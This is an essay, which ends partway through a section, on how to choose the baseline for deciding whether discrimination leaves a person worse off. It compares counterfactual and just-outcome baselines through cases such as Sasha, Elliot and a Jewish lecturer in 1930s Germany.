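# Baselines for Deciding Whether Discrimination Has Made a Person Worse Off

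## Why harm from discrimination needs a baseline

In moral philosophy and law, discrimination means treating people worse because of a group they belong to, such as a race, a sex or a religion. Many people think it is wrong because it harms people by leaving them worse off. To decide whether someone is worse off, we have to compare their actual situation with another one, which philosophers call the baseline. They disagree about what the baseline should be, and the choice matters because the same act can be a serious harm relative to one baseline and no harm at all relative to another.

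Bengtson's *Is Discrimination Harmful?* starts with a simple case. An employer turns down a Black applicant because she is Black, and would have hired her had she been white. Bengtson concludes that the discrimination clearly made her worse off, since she would otherwise have had the job. Few would disagree, but whether she is worse off depends on what her situation is compared with. Suppose she was living on 12,000 a year before she applied, the job pays 40,000, and she still lives on 12,000 after the rejection. Compared with the month before, she has lost nothing. Compared with the white applicant who got the job, she has 28,000 less, but so would someone the employer turned down for lack of qualifications. Compared with how she would have fared had the employer not discriminated, she also has 28,000 less, and that gap is due to the discrimination. Compared with how she would fare in a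 just society, it is hard to say how much worse off she is, because better schools might have put her in a profession that pays 60,000, or a fair wage for this kind of job might be 35,000.

### What counts as discrimination

It helps to fix what discrimination is before asking what is wrong with it. The Danish philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen has defended the explanation from harm at greater length than anyone else, and his definition is the usual starting point. As Lippert-Rasmussen (2006), in *Private Discrimination*, points out, the word has a very broad use, in which anyone who favours some people over others discriminates. It also has a condemning use, in which to discriminate just is to treat people impermissibly. Neither is much good for inquiry. On the broad use nearly everybody discriminates all day long, and on the condemning use nobody can sensibly ask whether all discrimination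 is wrong. Lippert-Rasmussen wants a sense narrow enough to pick out the familiar cases but neutral enough to leave that question open. On this definition, X discriminates against Y if:

- X treats Y differently from Z, or from how X would treat Z;
- the difference is disadvantageous to Y, or X believes that it is;
- the fact that Y and Z belong to different socially salient groups, or X's belief that they do, suitably explains the difference.

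A group is socially salient if perceived membership in it shapes how people deal with one another across many parts of life. Race, sex and religion are salient in this way, but green eyes and skill at making widgets are not, so a widget manufacturer who hires only skilled widget-makers is not discriminating in this sense. The words "suitably explains" also exclude some cases, as an example from Lippert-Rasmussen shows. In it, no man lives past seventy, no woman dies before a thousand, and doctors who can save only one patient always choose the one who has lived fewer years. They always choose men over women, but this is not sex discrimination, because they attach no significance to sex itself.

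The definition is non-moralized, meaning that its three conditions do not imply that the act is wrong. As an example of innocent group-based treatment, Lippert-Rasmussen describes a prison whose staff temporarily separate prisoners by race during a race riot.

Thomsen (2011), in *We Will Find the Black Man Who Did This*, a thesis on discrimination in criminal justice, follows most of the definition but drops social salience as unnecessary. Hellman (2014) raises a deeper objection in a review of *Born Free and Equal?*, Lippert-Rasmussen's book on discrimination. Under the book's definition, an employer discriminates by rejecting Jane for being a woman but not by rejecting her for having freckles. Hellman finds it hard to see what could justify this distinction except a view about what makes discrimination wrong, which the definition was meant to avoid. She suggests starting with undisputed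 cases, such as racial segregation in the United States, finding out why they were wrong, and using the answer to classify other cases. This seems a fair objection to the definition, but it makes little difference to the choice of baseline, because the rejected applicant suffers discrimination on all of these views and the question of what she is worse off than remains.

### The harm-based account

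The harm-based account holds that discrimination is wrong, when it is, because it makes people worse off. Lippert-Rasmussen formulated it in at least two ways. In the 2006 formulation, quoted by Kamishima (2023) in *Re-formalization of Individual Fairness*, discrimination is bad, when it is, "because it makes the discriminatees worse off" (discriminatees are the people discriminated against). In the later formulation, from *Born Free and Equal?* (2014) and quoted in full by Slavny and Parr (2015) in *Harmless Discrimination*, the people affected must be worse off than they would have been in "some suitable alternative situation" without the discrimination.

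The later wording refers to "people" where the earlier one refers to "discriminatees", so harm to bystanders can count too. Slavny and Parr find this awkward because it might make a third party who suffers some side effect the victim of the discrimination. The later wording also states the comparison explicitly, whereas the earlier one only implies a baseline through the words "worse off".

Slavny and Parr add that any full theory of harm has to settle two things. One is the currency, meaning the good whose loss counts as harm: income, satisfied preferences, wellbeing in some broader sense. The other is the measure, and this is where the baseline comes in. If *w* stands for how well a person fares in the chosen currency, then

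harm = *w*(baseline) − *w*(actual situation),

and the person is worse off exactly when the result is above zero. The currency fixes *w*. The phrase "some suitable alternative situation" stands in for the baseline, and it fixes rather little. In the alternative, the relevant act of discrimination is absent. Whether other employers are still prejudiced there, whether the applicant went to a decent school, and whether the employer does anything else unjust to her are all left open.

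If "suitable" meant only "whichever situation gives the right verdict", the account would explain nothing. Bengtson similarly argues that a defender of the account must specify the situation in a way that is neither arbitrary nor counterintuitive, and that the account must still explain by appeal to harm.

Even losing a job to discrimination is a less straightforward harm than it looks. In a footnote, Lippert-Rasmussen considers an applicant who loses a job this way in a society otherwise free of discrimination. She is harmed because she does not get the job, but there was only one job, so some applicant would have suffered that harm whatever the employer decided. Lippert-Rasmussen thinks the harms distinctive of discrimination tend to arise where it is common, because stigma spreads from one member of a group to the others and lost opportunities accumulate. A single refusal might do almost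 no damage by itself but belong to a set of refusals that does a great deal. He therefore wants to assess sets of acts as well as single ones. This affects the baseline, because imagining that one refusal had not happened gives a different alternative situation from imagining that none of them had.

One attraction of the harm-based account is that it can explain why ordinary discrimination differs morally from affirmative action. Ordinary discrimination mostly harms people who are already badly off, and affirmative action mostly does not. Lippert-Rasmussen strengthens the point by giving more weight to harms that fall on the worse off and on those who deserve them less.

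The main rivals to the harm-based account hold that discrimination is wrong because it is disrespectful. On one version, the wrong depends on the discriminator's state of mind, such as a belief that the discriminatee has a lower moral status than she really has. On another, which Hellman defends, discrimination is wrong because the act demeans her, whatever the discriminator was thinking. Neither version needs a baseline of welfare, so on both, discrimination can be wrong even when it leaves nobody worse off. Such cases are the main difficulty for the harm-based account.

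### Comparing a person with others, and with herself

Some of the confusion about "worse off" comes from conflating two kinds of comparison. An interpersonal comparison is between different people, such as a rejected applicant and the man who got the job. An intrapersonal comparison is between a person's situation and what it was earlier, or what it would have been if events had gone differently.

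Lippert-Rasmussen holds that the disadvantage in the definition of discrimination is interpersonal, meaning that it is measured against how other people are treated. His example is a privately funded aid agency that announces it will devote most, but not all, of its resources to helping white, male, middle-aged Protestants. People outside that group still get some help, so they are better off than before the agency existed and better off than if it had never acted. Few would deny that the agency still discriminates against them. If discrimination required making someone worse off than before, the agency would not be discriminating, which seems plainly wrong.

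Suppose the agency in the example has 1,000,000 to spend on 1,000 needy people and gives 800,000 to the favoured half. Each person in the other half gets 400. That is 400 more than they would have had if the agency had given nothing, but 600 less than if it had divided the money evenly. Neither alternative involves the discrimination, and Lippert-Rasmussen's verdict that the agency harms nobody depends on choosing the first. The example is therefore good evidence that discrimination can leave people better off than they were. It is weaker evidence that the people it disfavours are no worse off than they would have been without discrimination, because that depends on what the agency would have done instead.

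Lippert-Rasmussen imagines no aid at all because a private donor may have no duty to give. In a companion example, a philanthropist gives away everything he owns, but in a discriminatory way. Keeping the money would have been permissible, and those who get the smaller share can be better off than if he had kept it. Replacing "had the discrimination not happened" with "had the discriminator acted permissibly" therefore does not by itself show that they were harmed.

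Harm can also remain when the gap between groups closes. Thomsen imagines a group shut out of education because of race or sex, and then supposes that everyone else loses access as well. The harm to the first group shrinks somewhat, because part of the value of schooling lies in competing for things that others also want, and nobody now has that advantage. But most of the harm remains, because the group's members still have no education, and most of what they lost didn't depend on how other people were doing.

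Gardner argues in *Discrimination* that discrimination doesn't require a second person to compare with. In his variation on Defoe's novel, Robinson Crusoe refuses to work with Friday, the only other inhabitant of the island, because Friday is black. Crusoe discriminates against Friday even though there is nobody else for him to favour. Gardner finds the same idea in section 13 of Britain's Equality Act 2010, under which it is enough that the discriminator "treats or would treat" others better. Lippert-Rasmussen's definition can cover the case too, since its first condition also allows a comparison with how X *would* treat Z. Gardner also explains the purpose of the hypothetical comparison. Asking whether Crusoe would have worked with Friday had Friday been white is a way of finding out whether race was Crusoe's reason.

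That thought experiment does not show whether Friday lost anything. To find out, we have to keep Friday as he is and imagine Crusoe without the prejudice. Friday has lost a good deal if Crusoe is a capable carpenter, but he may be better off working alone if Crusoe is idle and bad-tempered. Changing the race of the person discriminated against is therefore a different supposition from removing the discrimination, even though the two usually give the same result in simple hiring cases like the one at the beginning.

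Both main candidates for a baseline are intrapersonal, meaning they compare the discriminatee with herself in some other situation. The comparison with other people remains part of Lippert-Rasmussen's definition of discrimination. An act can therefore count as discrimination because it treats her worse than others, without that settling whether it harmed her.

### Harm in one respect and harm overall

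A person can lose in one way and gain on balance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Discrimination* describes a man who fires a woman because he dislikes women, after which she finds a job with better pay. Losing her old job is a local harm, meaning a setback to one part of her life, but she has not suffered a global harm, because her life as a whole goes better. Gardner similarly says that someone who misses out on a job in a failing business may be lucky, but "still he missed out on a job".

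Choosing between local and global harm means deciding how much of a person's life to include. This is separate from choosing a baseline to compare it with, but the two choices interact. The woman's better-paid job offsets her firing only if she would not have found it anyway. If a recruiter was already about to call her, she would have had the higher salary even if her sexist boss had not fired her, so the salary does not offset the firing.

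Counting every local harm would mean that the fired woman was wronged whatever her later luck, but it also threatens to make discrimination wrong by definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. To discriminate against someone is already to disadvantage her in some respect. If that disadvantage is also the harm that makes the act wrong, then all discrimination is wrong in at least one way, whereas the neutral definition was meant to allow for discrimination that is not wrong at all. A defender of the harm-based account can reply that only global harm counts, or that only some local harms count, such as humiliation, which go beyond the disadvantage built into the definition. The first reply makes the baseline more important, since global harm depends on how the rest of the person's life would have gone.

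### A reason against an act, and a verdict on it

Finding that discrimination harmed someone does not settle whether it was wrong overall. An act is pro tanto wrong if something counts against it, even if other considerations outweigh that. It is wrong all things considered if one ought not to do it once all considerations are weighed. Thomsen notes that some writers, including Lippert-Rasmussen in 2006, use "bad" for the first and "wrong" for the second, so "the badness of discrimination" means what counts against it rather than a final verdict.

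Slavny and Parr illustrate the difference with affirmative action. A man who has never personally benefited from men's advantages loses a post because of a policy that favours women. They think he has a real complaint of unfairness, but that the policy's contribution to fairer opportunities overall may outweigh it. By contrast, they think harmful discrimination against people who have already profited from unfair background conditions is only *presumptively* wrong. The harm creates a suspicion of wrongdoing, but on reflection this proves groundless because the policy only takes away an unfair advantage.

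The choice of baseline affects whether that last group counts as harmed. Suppose someone earns 60,000 thanks to unfair advantages, would earn 50,000 in a just society, and falls to 50,000 when the policy comes in. Compared with life without the policy, he is 10,000 worse off, and a defender of the harm-based account has to explain why that harm does not count against the policy. Compared with a just society, he is no worse off, so there is no harm to explain. Using the just society as the baseline makes part of the moral assessment while measuring harm, rather than afterwards.

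### Where the two baselines come from

The distinction between baselines goes back to *The badness of discrimination* (Lippert-Rasmussen, 2006), which argues that discrimination is bad when and because it harms people, and criticises the account based on disrespect. Kamishima, a computer scientist who wants to match the article's ideas to fairness criteria in machine learning, reports that it discusses two baselines for deciding whether a person who was discriminated against is worse off. One is the situation she would have been in if nobody had discriminated against her, and the other is a just outcome.

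Later readers disagree somewhat about which of the two Lippert-Rasmussen favoured. Thomsen takes the 2006 article to use a moralized baseline, on which an act harms a person only if it leaves her worse off than she ought to be, and he agrees with it. Slavny and Parr read *Born Free and Equal?* as using a counterfactual measure, although a footnote there considers variants, including an ideal baseline on which everyone acts permissibly from then on. If both readings are right, Lippert-Rasmussen changed his mind between 2006 and 2014. The change may have been smaller than that suggests, because in *Private Discrimination*, also from 2006, he already asked how people would have fared without the discriminatory act.

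On the counterfactual baseline, a person who is discriminated against is worse off if she fares worse than she would have without the discrimination. On the just-outcome baseline, she is worse off if she fares worse than she would if things were just.

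## The counterfactual baseline

Philosophers use the counterfactual baseline for harms of every kind, including those that no person causes, and call the resulting view the counterfactual comparative account of harm. On this account, someone suffers harm when things go worse for her than they otherwise would have (Klocksiem 2012, *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm*). In *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, Immerman calls it the most popular current account of harm, though he rejects its standard form.

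Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, gives a more exact definition. An event harms a person overall if and only if she fares better in the closest possible world without that event than she does in the actual one. A possible world is a complete way that things could have gone, and the closest one is whichever most resembles the actual world while leaving out the event. That world supplies the baseline in the formula for harm:

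harm of an event = *w*(closest world without the event) − *w*(actual world).

Hanna argues that preventing a benefit can be a harm. This matters for hiring because a refusal takes nothing from the applicant that she already had. If someone steals a medicine on its way to a patient who will die without it, the theft harms the patient, even though she never had the medicine. But it doesn't follow that every failure to benefit someone is a harm. In Hanna's example, Batman considers giving Robin the Batmobile and decides not to. The closest world without that decision may be one where Batman dithers, forgets, or never considers giving the car away, and Robin doesn't get the car in any of these. As with the aid agency, whether a refusal to hire makes the applicant worse off depends on what would have happened otherwise. It does if the employer would have hired her but for his prejudice, but not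 if he would have left the post empty.

### Removing only the discriminatory act

Lippert-Rasmussen calls the simplest version the Straightforward Account. On this account, an act of discrimination harms someone if she is worse off now than she would be had the act not occurred. To make the comparison, we imagine the world without the act and its effects but with everything else unchanged, including other people's prejudices.

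Slavny and Parr, in *Harmless Discrimination*, discuss a case from Lippert-Rasmussen that poses a problem for this account. In Germany in the 1930s, the head of a university discriminates against a Jewish lecturer when deciding on promotions. The lecturer has to leave for the United States as a result, and his life there goes far better than it would have gone in Germany. Suppose his wellbeing is 80 in America and would have been 10 in Germany, under mounting persecution. The harm is then 10 − 80 = −70, a large benefit. The result is the same if the university turns away a Jewish applicant who then leaves the country and survives. If discrimination is wrong only when it makes people worse off, the head of the university did not wrong the lecturer, which is very hard to believe.

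The case is an example of pre-emption, in which one event prevents another from doing the same damage or worse. Hanna discusses a purer example from the philosopher Ben Bradley, in which Batman dies of a heart attack just before a flaming cannonball would have killed him. Batman would have died a moment later anyway, so on the counterfactual comparative account the heart attack did him no overall harm. Bradley and several others regard this as a serious defect in the account.

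Lippert-Rasmussen points out that the head of the university frustrated the lecturer's wish to be promoted. That is a local harm, but the lecturer's life as a whole still went far better. Anyone who bases the case on this setback alone also has to explain why the same reasoning doesn't make all discrimination wrong by definition.

### Removing later discrimination as well

The Straightforward Account seems to go wrong here because the alternative it uses is also full of discrimination. The lecturer would have fared badly in Germany only because other people would have persecuted him. Lippert-Rasmussen therefore considers the No-Discrimination Baseline Account, which compares the actual outcome with what would have happened if the act had not occurred *and* nobody else had discriminated afterwards. In that alternative, the lecturer gets his promotion and no dismissals or deportations follow.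 If he would have reached 90 there, he is 10 worse off in America, so on this account the discrimination harmed him.

This version also helps with a much more common situation. Suppose a firm in a segregated town turns down a Black applicant, and a whites-only union would have kept her from starting work anyway. On the Straightforward Account, the firm's refusal did not make her worse off. The more thoroughly a society discriminates, the more often a single act of discrimination will count as harmless in this way, which is an awkward result for a theory of what is wrong with discrimination. This version also removes the union's later discrimination from the baseline, so she would have had the job, and the refusal counts as a harm.

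The No-Discrimination Baseline Account, however, implies that the lecturer is worse off only if his German career, free of persecution, would have been better than his American one. If America offered better pay and laboratories than any German university, he might have reached only 70 at home, and then he is better off even on this account.

Taken literally, this account can also attribute to one person harm that others did. Suppose a newsagent refuses to sell a Jewish customer a newspaper, which lowers the customer's wellbeing by 1 unit, and the state later dismisses the customer from his job, which lowers it by another 50. Neither happens in the alternative, so the customer is 51 units better off there, and the newsagent's refusal counts as a harm of 51. A more careful version would remove from the alternative only the later discrimination that the act itself prevented. The newsagent prevented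 none, so the dismissal stays in the alternative and the refusal counts as a harm of 1. The head of the university prevented a great deal of later discrimination by driving the lecturer abroad, so this version would still remove that discrimination.

Neither version helps when something other than discrimination would have left the person even worse off. Suppose an employer discriminates against Sasha by not hiring her, and a stray bullet would have killed her if she had got the job. Her wellbeing is 40 without the job, would be 70 if she got it and lived, and counts as 0 if she dies. The bullet has nothing to do with anyone's prejudice, so it stays in the alternative on both versions, and the harm is 0 − 40 = −40. The permissible-conduct reading of the just-outcome baseline assumes that everyone acts permissibly from the time of the act onward. It would therefore remove the bullet if someone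 fired it wrongly, but not if it came from a blameless accident.

One could accept that Sasha was lucky and that the refusal did her no harm overall. This seems defensible as a claim about harm, and Sasha would presumably be glad of the refusal if she knew the facts.

The difficulty is the harm-based account's added claim that harm is what makes discrimination wrong. If that is true, the path of a bullet determines which of two employers did wrong, even though both turned people away out of the same prejudice and in the same words.

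### Elliot and the two votes

In Sasha's case the act prevents something worse, whereas in Elliot's it makes no difference. Elliot applies for a job, and either member of a two-person hiring committee can block him. One member votes against him out of prejudice. The other votes against him only because he is hungry and wants the meeting to end.

Without the prejudiced vote, the hungry member would still have blocked Elliot. Removing all later discrimination as well changes nothing, because hunger isn't discrimination. The prejudiced vote would also have blocked him without the hungry one. By this baseline, neither vote made him worse off, even though the two together kept him from getting the job. Philosophers call this overdetermination, where two causes operate at once and either would have been enough. Hanna's example is a man killed by two simultaneous shots, either of which would have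 killed him on its own.

The case depends on the hungry colleague. If both members had been prejudiced, Lippert-Rasmussen could have used his suggestion that we assess sets of discriminatory acts as well as single ones, since removing both votes would give Elliot the job. But a vote cast out of hunger isn't discriminatory, so it can't be part of such a set.

Even if a defender instead treats the committee's rejection as one act by one employer, we still have to decide what the committee does in a world without that rejection. Elliot presumably gets the job in that world, which would mean the rejection made him worse off. But if we remove only the committee's prejudice, it rejects him again, and if we imagine it deciding on merit, we have removed the hunger along with the prejudice.

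### Removing the act or removing the trait

The baselines so far remove something the discriminator did. Another option is to remove the trait that prompted it, and imagine the rejected woman as a man. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a "but for" test of this kind, in which we ask whether the victim would still have suffered the disadvantage in a nearby world where she lacked the trait and everything else stayed the same. Like the question of whether Crusoe would have worked with a white Friday, the test is meant to show whether the trait was the reason. Courts have their own versions, though it is seriously questionable whether anyone can change a person's race or sex while keeping the rest of her life fixed. Even if that were possible, removing the trait and removing the act can give different answers.

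Suppose a woman applies for a part-time job paying 30,000, and the manager rejects her because she is a woman. She lives on a women-only research grant of 35,000, which she could have kept alongside the job.

| Situation | Salary | Grant | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| What actually happened | 0 | 35,000 | 35,000 |
| Without the refusal | 30,000 | 35,000 | 65,000 |
| As a man | 30,000 | 0 | 30,000 |

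She is 30,000 worse off than she would have been without the refusal, but 5,000 better off than she would have been as a man. The second comparison hides the damage the manager did because it includes the grant, which he had nothing to do with.

Removing the trait can also reveal a loss that removing one act would miss. If both members of Elliot's committee had been prejudiced, removing one vote would have made no difference, but removing the trait would have changed both votes. For the Jewish lecturer, removing the trait gives much the same result as the No-Discrimination Baseline Account, since nobody would have persecuted him as a Jew. But it also removes any discrimination he suffered earlier in life and anything good that came to him through being Jewish.

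Sometimes there is no trait to remove. An employer who wrongly believes that an applicant is Muslim, and rejects him for it, discriminates against him on Lippert-Rasmussen's definition. Imagining the applicant as a non-Muslim changes nothing, because he already is one. We would have to imagine the employer without the false belief instead, and then the applicant would get the job.

Imagining the person without the trait doesn't solve the problem in Sasha's or Elliot's case. Without the trait, Sasha would get the job and be killed by the bullet, and Elliot would still face a hungry committee member. To measure how much worse off the act made the person discriminated against, it still seems better to imagine that the act didn't happen, because removing the trait also introduces unrelated differences, such as the grant.

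### Ishida's proposal

The philosopher Shu Ishida proposes that discrimination is pro tanto wrong to the extent that it leaves the discriminatees worse off than they would be without the discrimination in question. Like Lippert-Rasmussen, he uses comparisons between people only to define discrimination. He measures the loss that makes it wrong by comparing the same person's overall wellbeing with and without the discrimination.

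Ishida (石田, 2019), in *差別と危害* ("Discrimination and Harm"), also separates the wrong of discriminating from the wrong of the underlying act. Beating a man because he is gay is wrong partly because beating people is wrong. A theory of discrimination has to explain the further wrong of singling out gay men. This distinction makes little difference when an employer refuses to hire somebody, since not hiring a person is usually not wrong in itself. In cases of violence, we have to specify whether the alternative used for comparison is one without the beating or only one in which the victim isn't selected for being gay.

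In the same article Ishida has an answer to the case from 1930s Germany. In his version, a university president dismisses all the Jewish staff and has them expelled from the country, and every one of them finds a far better post in the United States. Ishida replies that this was luck. The president greatly raised the chance that their lives would go badly, and on Ishida's view harm depends on what could have happened and how probable it was, as well as on what did happen. In symbols, with *E* for the average over possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities,

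harm = *E*[*w* without the act] − *E*[*w* with the act].

Suppose a dismissed lecturer had one chance in ten of reaching 80 in America and nine chances in ten of ending up at 20. His prospects after dismissal come to 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 20 = 26. If his prospects in the old post were 50, the dismissal harmed him by 24, however well things turned out. This result depends heavily on the estimate of 50 for his old post. Somebody who foresaw the persecution might have put his prospects in Germany at 10, in which case dismissal improves them by 16. It would be odd if the president's act became less wrong the more clearly people could foresee the persecution.

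The proposal works well for Sasha. The chance of a stray bullet was tiny when the employer turned her down, so her prospects with the job were very close to 70, and the refusal left her worse off by nearly 30. Elliot's case is harder. If the hungry member had already made up her mind, he had no chance of the job with or without the prejudiced vote, so that vote did not make him worse off. If she was equally likely to vote either way, the prejudiced vote harmed him by taking away a 50 percent chance of the job.

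The original idea was that discrimination makes people worse off. Sasha's prospects were worse for a while, but she survived and isn't worse off. Someone who counts worsened prospects as harm can still say that the employer wronged her, but gives up some of the plain meaning of "worse off" to do so.

Ishida has since argued, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that people reasonably prefer not to suffer discrimination, and that frustrating this preference sets back one aspect of their wellbeing. This helps show that discrimination made Elliot worse off. Without the prejudiced vote he would still have lost the job, but only because of hunger, so his preference would have been satisfied. The argument helps less in Sasha's case, since a frustrated preference matters little compared with being alive. The encyclopedia objects that Ishida needs to explain why the preference is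 reasonable. He can't appeal to the harm of discrimination without circularity, and if he appeals to something else, that seems to be what makes discrimination wrong.

### Repairs from the theory of harm

Pre-emption and overdetermination are problems for the counterfactual comparative account in all its applications, so philosophers of harm have proposed many repairs without discrimination in mind. Some of these repairs keep the counterfactual comparison but imagine away more than the act itself. Hanna reports that Matthew Hanser considers a principle on which an event harms someone if she is worse off than she would have been had neither it nor any relevantly similar event occurred. Hanser doubts that anyone can say which events are relevantly similar without already relying on a view about harm.

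One option is a "same means" test, an idea associated with Judith Jarvis Thomson. The phrase could describe two rules, which give opposite results here. The first ignores any backup cause that would have worked by the same means as the discriminatory act. The hungry vote would have kept Elliot out by the same means as the prejudiced one, so we ignore it, and he is worse off for the prejudiced vote. A bullet works by different means from a refusal, so we still count it, and Sasha is not worse off. The second rule ignores backup causes that would have worked by *different* means. We then ignore the bullet, so Sasha is worse off, but we still count the hungry vote, so Elliot is not. The second rule also gives the wrong result in a simple rescue that Immerman describes, in which you push someone out of the path of a car and she skins her knee. The car would have injured her by different means,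 so we would have to ignore it and count the rescue as a harm.

Hanna discusses a case by Alastair Norcross in which Bobby Knight chokes a philosopher called Phil, who has enraged him. Knight has been applying his anger-management techniques, and without them he would have dismembered Phil. On the plain counterfactual account, the choking therefore benefits Phil, which seems absurd if Knight was free to leave him alone. Hanna proposes that for free acts we should imagine the agent performing no act of that type. The type depends on the agent's fundamental intention, which is the one that best explains both what he did and what he would otherwise have done. Knight's fundamental intention was to hurt Phil, so we compare the choking with a world where Knight doesn't try to hurt him.

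This is an improvement for some cases of discrimination. Suppose a manager denies a Black employee a promotion and would otherwise have fired him out of the same prejudice. On the Straightforward Account, the denial left the employee better off. Hanna's test instead compares his situation with one in which the manager neither denies him the promotion nor fires him, so the denial left him worse off. But the test covers only what the same agent would have done. It doesn't help with Sasha, whose employer didn't fire the bullet, or with the prejudiced committee member, who doesn't control his hungry colleague's vote. Hanna acknowledges that his revision doesn't change the Straightforward Account's verdict when one agent's act pre-empts another's, and he thinks that verdict is correct.

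Hanna does offer a weaker claim, that an event can be pro tanto harmful (harmful in a way that other effects may outweigh) if it belongs to a group of events that together harm the person. The two votes together deprived Elliot of the job, so each is pro tanto harmful. Similarly, Sasha would have been alive and employed if there had been neither a refusal nor a bullet, so the refusal arguably belongs to such a group too. This may be the best treatment of both cases available on the counterfactual comparative account. It leaves open which events belong in a group, and Hanna notes that a good account must include neither too many nor too few. De Villiers-Botha (2018) argues that Hanna's defence fails because of a flaw in the counterfactual comparative account itself.

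A temporal baseline avoids counterfactuals by comparing the person only with how she was before. Immerman objects with the case of a patient whose doctor slows the progress of a worsening disease. The patient is worse off after the treatment than before it, but because of the disease, and the treatment helped. Discrimination in hiring raises an even simpler problem. Sasha and Elliot had no job before they applied and have none afterwards, so neither is worse off than before. The same is true of the ordinary rejected applicant, whom any harm-based account has to cover.

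Zhou (2024), in *What it means for an event to harm*, defends a more sophisticated view related to the temporal one, that an event harms a person if and only if it *causes* her to be worse off, in some respect, than she was before. The doctor does no harm because the disease, not the treatment, causes the patient's decline. Zhou relies on common-sense judgements about causation and assumes that an event can cause an effect that would have occurred without it. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2022), in *Causal Accounts of Harming*, grant that causal accounts appear well equipped to handle the main problems of the counterfactual account, although Immerman notes that they also criticise the causal account that uses a temporal baseline.

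The causal half of Zhou's account lets us say that the prejudiced vote helped cause Elliot's rejection, even though he would have lost anyway. But the historical half implies that the vote didn't harm him, because losing out on a job doesn't leave him worse off than before. If the committee had been voting on whether to dismiss Elliot from a job he already held, the prejudiced vote would count as a harm. The account also counts the Jewish lecturer as harmed, because the head of the university caused him to lose his post and his home, and these are losses whatever would have happened to him in Germany. Sasha's refusal is not a harm unless it caused some further setback, such as distress, or unless we treat her earlier *chance* of the job as something she had and lost. Counting lost chances could let Zhou's account cover both Sasha and Elliot, but the account would then depend mostly on the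 claim that a chance is itself a good, and Elliot's chance was already gone if his hungry colleague had already decided how to vote.

Immerman himself proposes that you harm someone if you leave her worse off than she would have been if you had done nothing to her. He thinks the alternative to an act should be neutral, since almost any act looks good compared with dismemberment. This baseline suits assaults better than hiring. On a natural reading, an employer who does nothing to an applicant doesn't hire her, so a discriminatory refusal leaves her no worse off than doing nothing would have. On that reading, Sasha and Elliot are not harmed, and again neither is the ordinary rejected applicant.

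Contrastive accounts allow more than one comparison. Northcott, in *Harm and Causation*, treats harm as being caused to be worse off and uses a contrastive account of causation, so whether someone was harmed depends on which alternative we have in mind. The refusal harmed Sasha compared with being hired and surviving, but benefited Sasha compared with being hired and shot. Elliot lost a job compared with a decision on merit, but lost nothing compared with a decision by the hungry member alone. So a contrastive account can count both as harmed, but only because we picked the alternatives that give that result. Norcross, who lets the context of a conversation settle the appropriate alternative, concludes that harm can't play a fundamental role in ethics. Eggleston (2025), in *Some Acts Really Harm*, defends the standard account against him, arguing that in essence no act really harms anyone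 if Norcross is right. A harm-based account of discrimination can't accept that conclusion. Thieme, in *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit*, tries to restrict the choice by arguing that each situation raises particular questions about a person's interests, and that only some alternatives are relevant to those questions. To apply this to Sasha, we would need a reason to exclude the alternative in which Sasha is shot, other than wanting to call the refusal a harm.

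### Tying the loss to the act

Despite these failures, the counterfactual baseline has a strong claim to be the right starting point, because it connects the discriminatee's loss to what the discriminator did. Immerman illustrates this with medical research. To learn whether a treatment works, researchers compare patients who received it with similar patients who didn't. Both groups have the disease, so its effects cancel out. The Straightforward Account makes the same kind of comparison for discrimination. If the rejected applicant went to a bad school, she went to it whether or not this employer discriminated against her, so the school's effect on her cancels out too. The remaining difference is the 28,000 a year she lost because this employer rejected her.

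This makes the baseline well suited to deciding what a particular discriminator should answer for. It also requires no theory of a just society, only knowledge of what would have happened. That may be hard to find out, but much ordinary evidence bears on it, such as whether the employer filled the post, whom he hired, and how he treated similar applicants.

The repairs that do most for Sasha and Elliot tend to weaken this connection. Removing other people's later discrimination can make a newsagent responsible for the acts of a state. Counting prospects makes the employer responsible for a loss that Sasha never suffered, and grouping the two votes makes the prejudiced member's share of the harm depend on his colleague's appetite. It therefore seems best to keep the Straightforward Account for ordinary cases, where nothing worse would have happened otherwise and there was no second cause,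 and to use the narrower form of the No-Discrimination Baseline Account where the only thing the act prevented was more discrimination. Under this approach, Sasha and Elliot still have no overall loss that anyone can trace to prejudice.

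## The just-outcome baseline

On the counterfactual baseline, Sasha and Elliot lose nothing overall, because a bullet would have killed her and a hungry colleague would have blocked him anyway. The just-outcome baseline compares a person's situation with how she would fare if things were just. Much of what distorts the counterfactual comparison, such as persecution or careless voting, is itself unjust, so we can hope that the just-outcome baseline excludes it.

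"If things were just" can mean two things, which the literature tends to conflate. In *Born Free and Equal?* (2014), as *Harmless Discrimination* reports, the ideal baseline is the situation in which everyone else acts permissibly from the time of the discriminatory act onward (the permissible-conduct reading). In *The badness of discrimination* (2006), as Kamishima reports it, the ideal is what the discriminatee would have in a just outcome (the just-distribution reading).

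Suppose an applicant went to very bad schools and an employer then rejects her out of prejudice, leaving her wellbeing at 40. If everyone had acted permissibly from the day of the refusal, she would have got the job and reached 55 despite her poor schooling. In a just society, she would have had a proper education and reached 65. She is therefore 15 worse off on the permissible-conduct reading and 25 worse off on the just-distribution reading.

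### Everyone acts permissibly from now on

The permissible-conduct reading is another version of the counterfactual baseline, since we still change what people did and follow the effects. The Straightforward Account removes one act, the No-Discrimination Baseline Account also removes later discrimination, and the permissible-conduct reading removes later wrongs of every kind. All three leave everything before the act unchanged.

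Sasha's wellbeing is 40 without the job. With the job, it would be 70 if she lived and 0 if she died. Suppose the bullet comes from a bank robbery near the office. Robbing banks is impermissible, so there is no robbery in the alternative, Sasha lives, and the refusal leaves her 70 − 40 = 30 worse off. The result is the same if a police officer fired the shot while lawfully aiming at the robber, because without the robbery the officer has no reason to shoot. If instead an earthquake knocks an antique pistol off a museum wall and it fires, nobody has done anything wrong. The bullet therefore still kills Sasha in the alternative, and the refusal leaves her 40 better off.

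Whether the employer harmed her therefore still depends on a bullet he did not know about. This is some improvement, however, on the Straightforward Account, which implies that the refusal benefits her in both cases.

Elliot does better. A committee member who rejects an applicant to get to lunch sooner fails in her duty to consider him, so this baseline excludes her vote along with the prejudiced one, and Elliot gets the job if he was the best candidate. If she had instead made an honest mistake about his references, her vote would presumably be permissible and would still count.

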